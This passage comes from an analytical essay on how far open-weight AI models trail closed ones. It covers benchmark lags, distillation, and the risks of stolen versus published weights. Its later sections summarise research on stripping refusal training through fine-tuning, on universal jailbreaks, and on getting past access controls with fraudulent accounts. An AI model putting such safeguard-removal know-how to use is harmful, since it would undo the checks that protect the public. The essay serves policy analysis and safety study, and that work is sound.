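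An open-weight model that trails by six months or more can still do real damage. By the end of October, Epoch AI had also found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, for about $1,000 each.

How Kimi K3 compares with closed models depends on the choice of benchmarks. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks and reported that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 test vision or tool use, and none test hacking, biology, chemistry or very long documents. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, scaling01 put Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American frontier. A preliminary ECI estimate put the lag at 4.4 to 5.3 months.

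Such differences arise partly because developers can train on public benchmarks, deliberately or by accident, but have much less chance to train on private ones. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, tried to measure this effect. It set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and recorded the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 crossed the same ones in January 2025, which gives a lag of 4.3 months.

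Open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to six months on the study's public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on its private ones. Both sets showed similar trends over time, which makes it less likely that a few odd tests caused the difference. But some of the "private" benchmarks were only partly private, and the study used a language model, with human checks, to choose which comparisons to include.

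CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 show the same pattern within a single assessment. CAISI built PortBench, a private benchmark in which a model must rewrite software in another programming language. The other benchmarks in the table are public.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
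| PortBench (rewriting software) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |

GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on the public software benchmark and by 36 points on CAISI's private one. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on the private benchmark. Keeping a benchmark private doesn't fully explain the wider gap, since the gap is also wide on ExploitBench, which is public. ExploitBench is also much harder than the science questions, on which all four models score above 90% and have little room to differ.

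### Backward-looking and forward-looking lags

The figures so far are backward-looking lags, which measure how long ago the best closed models were as capable as the best open-weight model is now. A forward-looking lag is how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed models. Nobody can measure that until it happens, so any current figure is a forecast. As scaling01 notes, the forecast depends on assumptions about computing power, talent and how much AI speeds up the development of new models.

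If open-weight and closed models improved steadily at the same rate, the two lags would be equal, but a sudden jump makes them differ. Suppose closed models gain one point a month and open-weight models follow six months behind. Then a closed model jumps by seven points. The backward-looking lag is still six months, because the best open-weight model still matches the closed frontier of six months ago. At their usual pace, open-weight models need six months to reach the closed frontier's level from before the jump and seven more to make up the jump, so the forward-looking lag is now 13 months.

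In this example, the backward-looking lag would stay at six months for half a year after the jump, then grow by a month every month until it reached 13 months. Anyone relying on it would learn about the longer delay six months late.

Claude Mythos Preview was a jump of about this size in hacking ability. On its Cyber-ECI, Epoch AI found the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, so a lag of around six months would delay its effect on the backward-looking figure until about October. The joint tests of Kimi K3 are consistent with this, since the model improved on GLM-5.2 but never achieved the most serious kind of exploit.

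Epoch considers the jump in hacking ability clear for building exploits but uncertain for finding flaws. Large companies reported many more serious flaws after they got access to Mythos Preview, but they were also spending far more on the search. The security startup AISLE claims that even some small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. If so, open-weight models may be close behind in finding flaws but much further behind in exploiting them.

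For general ability, scaling01 estimated that Mythos Preview would score 161 on the ECI, against 155.5 for Kimi K3, and extended the trends of Chinese developers to forecast when they would reach 161. Moonshot's trend reaches it in late December 2026 and Z.ai's at the end of that month, between eight and nine months after Mythos Preview. The trend for Chinese models as a whole reaches it after 11 months. These forecasts assume that past rates of improvement continue, and the Mythos score is converted from Anthropic's own version of the index.

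In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave an estimate of six to 12 months. As a measure of how far open-weight models already trailed, that range is too long for most of the later results, which run from about three to seven months. Its lower half fits the private benchmarks and CAISI's result for DeepSeek V4-Pro, but no measurement so far supports 12 months. The estimate looks better as a forecast of how long open-weight models would take to match Mythos Preview, since it covers nearly all of scaling01's range.

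### Late 2026: shrinking, steady or growing?

In *Prediction* (June 2026), Dborin fitted a straight line to open-weight models' lag on the Artificial Analysis index and found that it would reach zero on 3 December. Dborin did not take the result seriously. The average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months, and much of the improvement had come from coding.

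Open-weight models did not catch up by December. On the day the line had projected they would, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The 93-day gap is shorter than most of the other estimates. It also means that, on the scores Raschka used, an open-weight model had reached the closed frontier of 1 September and so had at least matched every model on the chart from the spring.

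Other evidence from the same weeks suggests a larger gap. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 points on the Artificial Analysis index, against 65 for Anthropic's Fable 5.2. It also reported a projection that tighter controls on chips and on copying from closed models could widen the gap to nine months. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its index in ways that slightly lowered the Chinese models' scores, so the 18-point gap can't be compared directly with earlier ones.

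In September, Mozilla estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by three to six months. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* used that estimate as its starting point and gave a headline figure of four months. The same month, Epoch AI found open-weight models about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly, which requires a model to interpret photographs.

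| Date | Source | What was compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI, average since January 2023 | 3 |
| 2025 | AISI | Hacking, models from January to September | 6–10 |
| Early 2026 | 4o4 AI | Length of hacking tasks, GLM-5 | 5.7 |
| May 2026 | Signal and Syntax, on CAISI's tests | Several fields, DeepSeek V4-Pro | About 8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | ECI, average since January 2026 | 4 (6 under the strict rule) |
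| 2026 | Comparison of 17 benchmarks | Public and private benchmarks | 4–6 public, 8–10 private |
| June 2026 | Dborin | Average over 18 benchmarks | Just under 5 |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 6 overall, 4 in hacking |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Preliminary ECI, Kimi K3 | 4.4–5.3 |
| September 2026 | Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla's estimate | Open-weight models generally | 3–6 |
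| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | About 7 |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cyber-ECI, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 |

The table doesn't show a clear trend. AISI found that the lag in hacking was shorter than in 2025, while Epoch's average for general ability rose from three months to four. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. The later hacking figure of six to seven months doesn't prove that the lag grew again after July, because Epoch and AISI used different tests.

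Measuring how the lag changes over time is harder than measuring it at one moment. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using one fixed set of benchmarks for the whole history, because each benchmark is useful only for a limited period. An old benchmark eventually becomes too easy for all models, and the lag on it appears to vanish. A new one may be so hard that only the latest closed models score at all.

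### Which way the estimates err

Several of the likely errors in measuring the lag make it look shorter than it is. Training aimed at public benchmarks raises the scores of open-weight models more than their general ability. Saturated benchmarks hide differences between the best models. Tests run just after an open-weight model's release miss the months in which closed models move ahead again. Benchmarks also tend to use short, checkable tasks, and developers of closed models probably learn more from business customers about the messier work that benchmarks leave out.

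Epoch AI also leaves out unreleased models, because it can score only models with enough public results. Laboratories may have a model for some time before they release it. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that American companies' months of testing before release make Chinese developers look much stronger, because they can use the time to keep improving their scores. Counting the lag from the day a closed model was ready would lengthen it by that delay.

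Other errors make the lag look longer. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's scores. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. Many benchmarks test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to cross a threshold first by luck. Developers of closed models have also had some access to supposedly private benchmarks, so part of their lead on those tests may come from familiarity.

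Errors that understate the lag are probably larger than errors that overstate it. Moving from public to private benchmarks adds about four months to the measured lag, and it would take severe hosting faults or a lot of luck to explain all of that. A reasonable estimate of the lag in 2026 is therefore six months or more for general ability and four to seven months for hacking.

However, the gap between open-weight and closed models can be smaller than these figures suggest for someone who can use only publicly available models. CAISI switched off the outer safeguards of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to measure the most they could do. Paying customers get the safeguarded versions, which block some requests that an open-weight model will carry out.

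## How outsiders catch up without stealing weights

Outsiders stay within months of the leading developers despite having far less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and that OpenAI's advantage was larger still. The essay considers three ways a developer with a tenth of the computing power could keep up, none of which requires stealing weights. It could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on answers from the leaders' models.

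Epoch AI asks whether each route helps small developers more than large ones. A new method that halves the compute everyone needs leaves a tenfold gap between them unchanged.

### Inventing better methods

Developers with little compute have produced important ideas. DeepSeek invented multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs, and group relative policy optimisation, which trains a model by comparing several of its answers to the same question. A shortage of compute may encourage such work. An untested method that fails wastes more compute in a very large training run, so the leading developers have more reason to stick to proven methods.

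Epoch still expects the leaders to invent faster. AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, so a richer company can test more ideas and check that they still work at scale. Some inventions, such as the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, also save more compute in larger training runs. The leaders also pay junior researchers more, around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The Transformer and the first reasoning models came from Google and OpenAI, which supports Epoch's view.

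In *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast, Nathan Lambert and Florian Brand give the outsiders more credit. Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, is coming to believe that Chinese laboratories get more capability for their money, though he can't say why. Brand, who works at the AI company Prime Intellect, describes teams of two or three hundred people in their mid-twenties who all work on one model. These companies also have far fewer customers to serve, which leaves more of their chips free for research. A Moonshot engineer told Lambert that it also helps that the company is trying to catch up rather than push the frontier.

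### Copying ideas and hiring people

Developers can catch up with fewer resources partly because a competitor's success shows them which ideas are worth pursuing. In 2021, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months. The team knew the outline of the design but not the exact architecture or training method. Their program, RoseTTAFold, scored 80.3% on a measure of structural accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch estimates that it used about half as much training compute.

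Reasoning models spread in a similar way. After OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, several laboratories built their own within months. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. According to a rumour mentioned in the essay, Anthropic needed only about two weeks to reproduce the technique.

Cloutier and colleagues see this as a cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead and the others work out what it did and replicate it. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first reasoning model, but only 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5, which opened the next era. They conclude that the time needed to catch up halves with each era, but that trend is based on only three eras and on models and benchmarks they chose.

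Ideas spread through several channels, many of them legal. Researchers publish papers, change jobs and talk to friends. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, writes that people in Silicon Valley accept that employees go home and discuss their companies' latest technical secrets. Chinese laboratories share more deliberately and build on one another's published work, so a method one of them develops can soon reach the rest.

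The leaders also benefit from these exchanges. They read the open literature, and they gain researchers as well as lose them. OpenAI staff have gone to Mistral, but the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Copying also takes time. A developer that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model with it, while the leaders kept advancing. Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could just copy what works.

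### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation gives an outsider something closer to the leader's model. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* traces the term to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In the original method, a student model learns to match all of a teacher model's probabilities by minimising −Σ *p*(*x*) log *q*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is the teacher's probability for token *x* and *q*(*x*) is the student's.

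A company's customers usually see only the finished text, so a rival trains its model to predict that text instead. People now call this distillation too. It passes on less information per token but requires no access to the weights.

DeepSeek tested the approach by training versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on about 800,000 examples from its own model, R1, or roughly four billion tokens. Sizes in the table are active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token. R1 uses only part of its network at a time, so its full size is larger than the number listed.

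| Model | Active parameters | AIME (maths competition) | MATH (maths problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

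The seven-billion-parameter student kept 95% of its teacher's score on MATH but only 69% on GPQA. Epoch estimates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of several on GPQA and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH. A developer that wants one narrow skill can therefore save far more compute than one that wants a good general model.

For general ability, Epoch found only rough evidence. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included some distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but other improvements may explain part of that. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet human judges preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. GPT-5-mini does considerably worse on some other tests, particularly those that require a lot of factual knowledge.

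From this, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. It finds distillation the most convincing of the three explanations for how outsiders keep up, because it helps them more than it helps the leaders. All three routes together would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it.

### Anthropic's allegations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it said the companies got access through resellers that spread requests over large networks of accounts and replaced each one that Anthropic banned. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

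The token estimates in the table assume 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure that Epoch takes from Lambert.

| Developer | Exchanges alleged | Approximate tokens | What Anthropic says the developer wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5 billion | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 34 billion | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
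| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130 billion | Coding by agents, tool use |

If that assumption is roughly right, DeepSeek collected less text than it had used to train the Qwen students, while MiniMax collected over 30 times as much. Content matters as well as volume. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out step by step the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning too. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

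Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata, signs of the infrastructure behind the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same behaviour. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek of distillation, according to Tech.co's *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude*.

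The three companies do not appear to have answered Anthropic's post in public. That summer, China's Ministry of Commerce responded to a later accusation that Moonshot had distilled American models to build Kimi K3. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, it said the American claims lacked any actual evidence and applied a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. At least one American company, Thinking Machines, used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early post-training of its Inkling model, according to Sequoia's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Kimi K2.5 is open-weight, however, so Thinking Machines didn't need false accounts to get it.

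Anthropic published totals and descriptions but not the underlying records, so outsiders can't check whom it identified or how it counted. Even accurate records would show only what the companies asked Claude, not which answers they used in training or how much their models improved. Anthropic also claims that these companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. It offers no measurement of that effect, and it uses the claim to argue for export controls on chips, which would also protect its own lead.

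### How much distillation explains

Lambert thinks distillation matters less than it used to because developers now train models differently. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers, and a stronger model's answers make good examples. In reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of the improvement, the model attempts tasks itself and training reinforces whatever succeeded. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) likewise argues that although a stronger model's outputs help greatly in starting off a reasoning model, they are not the main driver of Chinese progress.

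The technology writer Ben Thompson argues, by contrast, that reinforcement learning makes distillation more useful, because a strong model can grade a weaker one's attempts. Lambert and Brand reply that grading the tens of millions of attempts in a large training run through a rival's service would be slow and extremely expensive. Anthropic's figures partly support both sides. DeepSeek used Claude for grading, according to Anthropic, but its 150,000 exchanges would cover less than 1% of a run of 20 million attempts. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are much closer to that scale, although Anthropic doesn't list grading among their purposes.

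Researchers also don't know which teacher is best. Lambert says that attempts to improve open training data by switching to a stronger teacher have repeatedly failed, and that a leading public dataset still relies on QwQ-32B, an old reasoning model. If an older open model teaches about as well as Claude, then cutting off access to Claude would do little to hold outsiders back. Lambert adds in *How distillation is used today* that strong open-weight models remove the need to use closed ones as teachers. He describes himself as an advocate of open models, but the failed attempts he reports are evidence against treating distillation as simple copying.

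*Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?* (Xu, 2026) reports on visits to most of the leading Chinese laboratories, including the three that Anthropic accused. Xu expects that ending distillation would temporarily set some of them back. Independent laboratories would suffer most, while large technology companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have valuable data of their own.

### From a tenfold gap to a lag of months

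Outsiders would eventually match any given model even without distillation, because training becomes more efficient every year. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, an outsider with a tenth of a leader's training compute can match the leader's current model in about 15 months if it benefits fully from this progress, because that is how long efficiency takes to improve tenfold (ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years).

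If distillation cuts the outsider's needs to a third, efficiency has to improve only 3.3 times, which takes eight months. If distillation cuts them to a fifth, catching up takes less than five months. Most of the measured lags fall in or near this range, so a several-fold saving could plausibly explain how outsiders stay so close.

The calculation is only a rough guide. Epoch's tenfold gap is in total spending on compute, and the gap in training compute may be smaller. Outsiders' budgets also grow, which shortens the wait. The result depends most on how fast efficiency improves. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a much higher rate for developers behind the frontier. If efficiency improved 60-fold a year, a tenfold gap would last less than seven months, even without distillation. One complication raised in discussion of the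 post is that reasoning models do more of their computation when people use them, so a model that is cheap to train may be expensive to run.

### GLM-5.3, trained further on the same base

GLM-5.3 is an example of how an outsider can improve a model without training a new base model. Developers first train a base model on a huge body of text, then post-train it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, about two months after GLM-5.2. According to Z.ai's model card, both versions use the same base model, and all of GLM-5.3's gains came from post-training.

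*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an earlier model in the series, describes the general training method. Z.ai trained the base model on 27 trillion tokens, extended the length of text it could handle, and then applied reinforcement learning in three stages, covering reasoning, work as an agent and general use. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai scaled up the reinforcement learning. It built more training environments, which are simulated workspaces where the model attempts a task and software scores the result. It designed these environments to resemble real engineering and research work.

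In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 28.3% on Terminal Bench 3.0, which tests command-line work, up from GLM-5.2's 4.6%. On ExploitBench, the score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. The earlier figure matches the 24% that the British and American institutes reported for GLM-5.2, which lends some credibility to Z.ai's testing. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* also cites an outside ranking of models on difficult software projects, in which GLM-5.3 came second to Anthropic's Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 came fifth.

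Closed models kept a clear lead in building working attacks. GLM-5.3 completed 130 ExploitGym tasks in six hours, while eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) gives 247 for Anthropic's Mythos 5. But Z.ai more than tripled its own result in about two months, from 39 with GLM-5.2, and it says the hacking ability developed faster than it expected as it scaled up post-training.

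Interconnects treats the release as evidence against the distillation explanation, since a developer can't simply distil training environments or the systems that run them. But Anthropic says that distillers also use Claude to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, which suggests that part of the work of building environments can be distilled. Anthropic didn't accuse Z.ai, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that Z.ai hasn't disclosed the training data specific to GLM-5.3. Because the base model is unchanged, the gains can't come from a larger or better base, but they could still come from the help of another company's model.

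Outsiders can also buy training material. Interconnects reports that American data companies have started selling to Chinese laboratories, which may be getting many of the same training environments as the American leaders. Lambert stresses that the size of this trade is very uncertain. Z.ai also had an easier task than its larger rivals, since GLM-5.3 handles only text and focuses on coding, while OpenAI and Anthropic have to serve a much wider range of customers.

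### What would lengthen the lag

A wider compute gap is the most obvious way for the leaders to pull ahead. In April 2026, Epoch AI guessed that the overall gap hadn't changed much but saw reasons to expect it to grow. American companies were building data centres costing tens of billions of dollars each, while export controls and a weaker domestic chip industry held Chinese developers back. Epoch thought the capability gap between the two countries was unlikely to narrow much for two or three years. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, has said the capability gap may be widening.

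The leaders could also keep their best models away from the public, since nobody can distil a model they can't query. Brand expects the most advanced models to become inaccessible, as happened with Mythos Preview, while slightly weaker ones become cheap and common. Withholding the best models would slow distillation most for new abilities that older models don't have. Xu thinks the effect would be small because many Chinese laboratories don't depend on distillation, and withholding a model doesn't stop outsiders from inventing or copying methods.

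AI-assisted research might widen the gap even if the difference in compute stayed the same. A leading laboratory can use more copies of a better model for its own research, and it can start before anyone outside has seen the model. In April, Epoch described the benefit as perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. Interconnects raises the possibility of an opposite effect if models improve through user feedback, because companies that release sooner would gain more from it.

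Open-weight models would also fall further behind if their developers stopped publishing. Alibaba had kept its best models closed since mid-2024 while releasing most of the others, then announced in July 2026 that its next large Qwen model would be open-weight. Baidu moved from closed to open models after DeepSeek released R1. Closing its models wouldn't slow a developer's progress, but it would lengthen the lag between open and closed models. The developer's new capabilities would stay out of public hands as long as it protected its weights.

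### What would shorten it

Chinese developers are finding more compute despite the export controls. Lambert believes that the use of restricted chips, smuggled into China or rented in countries such as Malaysia, has increased massively in recent months. Chinese chips are also improving. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained its LongCat model entirely on them, and Brand considers this very likely true. Domestic chips that are less suitable for training can still run models, which frees Nvidia chips for training and speeds up the many trial attempts that reinforcement learning requires.

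More efficient models also bring capabilities to people with no data centre. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a single top gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the best from six to 12 months earlier. The comparison used benchmarks of science, general knowledge and overall ability. Epoch warned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in practical use may be longer. The R1 results support this warning because the smaller students kept most of their mathematical ability but lost much of their scientific ability.

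Open-weight developers make small models easier to produce. Once a large model is public, other people can train smaller ones on its outputs without having to get past a closed developer's restrictions.

### What a floor against theft leaves open

A security floor that covers only weight theft doesn't directly block any of these routes. Encrypting the weights doesn't stop an outsider from inventing a method, reading a published paper or buying training environments from a supplier. Background checks and access controls might deter an employee from taking confidential research, but they don't stop researchers from taking what they know to a new employer.

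Distillation gets round the security floor because it trains a model on another model's answers, which the leading developers sell. Even excellent protection against weight theft, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network, does not help if the company also answers millions of questions from fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's defences against distillation are mostly separate from weight security. It has tightened identity checks, built systems that detect suspicious patterns of requests and shared information with other companies.

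The floor keeps distillers at a disadvantage compared with someone who stole the weights. A thief would have the teacher's full probabilities and not just its text, could read any reasoning that the service hides, and would pay no fees and face no bans. With enough chips to run both models, the thief could also use the stolen model to grade millions of attempts by the model it is training, which would remove Lambert and Brand's main objection to distillation during reinforcement learning.

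Weight security therefore slows outsiders most when the leader also restricts access to the model. If anyone can buy access, outsiders can get part of the benefit of having the weights through distillation, however well the leader guards them. If only the leader and a few trusted customers can use the model, theft may be the only way to distill it, and outsiders without a copy have to rely on slower routes.

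## What published weights offer compared with stolen ones

A thief may want to run a stolen model, for hacking or for help with a weapon, rather than use it to train a rival. For that purpose, a published model of equal ability is usually the better choice because it is free to download and easier to run, and its safeguards are no harder to remove. Theft then makes sense mainly when the stolen model can do something that no published model can.

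### Ability, cost and hardware

A stolen model's main advantage is greater ability, but how much greater depends on the task. In the British and American tests of summer 2026, the best closed models could run code of their choice on a target, while Kimi K3 never managed it. A thief who wanted that ability had no published substitute. Kimi K3 could already attack small, weakly defended networks, though much less reliably than the closed models, so a thief who wanted to attack such networks would have gained only reliability by stealing a closed model.

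A theft may take a team of professional hackers or a bribed employee, and the thief then needs as much hardware as anyone else running a model of the same size. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, or 1.51 terabytes of weights, according to Willison's *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* notes that running an altered copy of GLM-5.3 at a workable level would take enormous computing power.

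Users of a published model can avoid buying hardware, because many companies host such models and charge by the token. A thief who gave a stolen model to a commercial host would risk discovery, so the thief has to buy or rent chips and get the software working without the developer's help. A state can do this easily, but a small criminal group may find the hardware a bigger obstacle than the theft. Hosts can watch for misuse, though, so someone who wants no oversight needs private hardware even for a published model.

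### Why safeguards don't survive publication

A developer can't monitor or ban the users of a copy running on someone else's machine, whether the weights were stolen or published. Refusal training stays in the weights, but it mostly changes how a model responds and leaves its knowledge intact, so further training can bring that knowledge back out. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can consistently undo even methods designed to resist such tampering.

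People who download a published model can often get a version with the safeguards already removed, while a thief with a secret copy would have to remove them alone. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel found thousands of versions of open-weight models on Hugging Face whose safeguards had been deliberately removed, including hundreds derived from OpenAI's gpt-oss.

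In 2026, the safety nonprofit SaferAI compared GLM-5.2 with closed models on offensive hacking and dual-use biology, meaning research that could serve either medicine or weapons. According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in ability, and it refused none of the tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. CAISI, however, found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests. Differences in wording may explain the conflicting results.

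SaferAI's result shows a large difference between downloading GLM-5.2 and paying for Opus 4.7, but that difference may not hold for a stolen copy of Opus 4.7, because the thief could remove the refusals. Good safeguards on a closed model therefore make its weights more attractive to steal, since criminals get less out of the paid service.

Users can get past the safeguards on closed services too. Far.ai, another nonprofit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that work across many kinds of request) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The companies can at least patch those weaknesses for every user at once.

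The consequences grow with the model's ability. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own and that simple methods usually defeat its safeguards. They published the analysis for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but the safeguards finding matches what government testers saw in earlier open-weight models.

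### Secrecy and irreversibility

A published model has many more users than a stolen one, but everyone knows it exists, so defenders can download it, measure what it can do and prepare. After a secret theft, the victims of an attack may not know that anyone outside the developer has the model, and outside testers may never have examined it if the developer had not released it. A spy agency could value that secrecy more than the months of lead the stolen model gives it over published ones.

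Publication also gives defenders a tool that theft doesn't. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos considers this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

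Nobody can recall weights once they have been stolen or published, but copies of a published model spread quickly. If someone discovers a new danger after release, the publisher can issue a safer version, but the old one stays in circulation. People may also find better tools and training methods for the old version, so tests at release can underestimate what it will eventually be able to do.

The permanence of a release matters less once more capable models are published, since attackers will switch to those. In that case, the release does harm mostly by making an ability public earlier than it otherwise would have been.

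### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release or theft adds to the risk from models and tools people already have. If *H*(*S*) is the expected harm when people have a set of tools *S*, the marginal risk of releasing a model *m* is *H*(*S* + *m*) − *H*(*S*). When *S* already contains a published model that is just as useful for causing harm, the difference is close to zero.

The argument for publishing is that withholding a model prevents harm only if would-be attackers can't get the same help elsewhere. If they can, keeping the model closed gives up the benefits of openness without making anyone safer.

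The argument that marginal risk is low depends on how closely the available models match the new one. A high general score doesn't establish that an available model is as useful as the new one for biology or hacking. A closed model belongs in *S* only to the extent that attackers can get past its safeguards. Two models with equal scores on a dangerous task can still differ in how much they cost to run or how often their output contains made-up facts.

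### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to measure how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They further trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models using reinforcement learning and OpenAI's own tools, and never released the altered versions.

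One round of training cut refusal rates on unsafe requests to nearly zero and left general ability intact. The team then trained the model for biology, using web browsing and a mix of public and internal data. Separately, they trained it for hacking, using 264 capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden string of text.

They compared the results with those of three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and one closed model, OpenAI's o3. For biology, they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to approximate what a determined user might get from the paid service.

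| Biology test | What it measures | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
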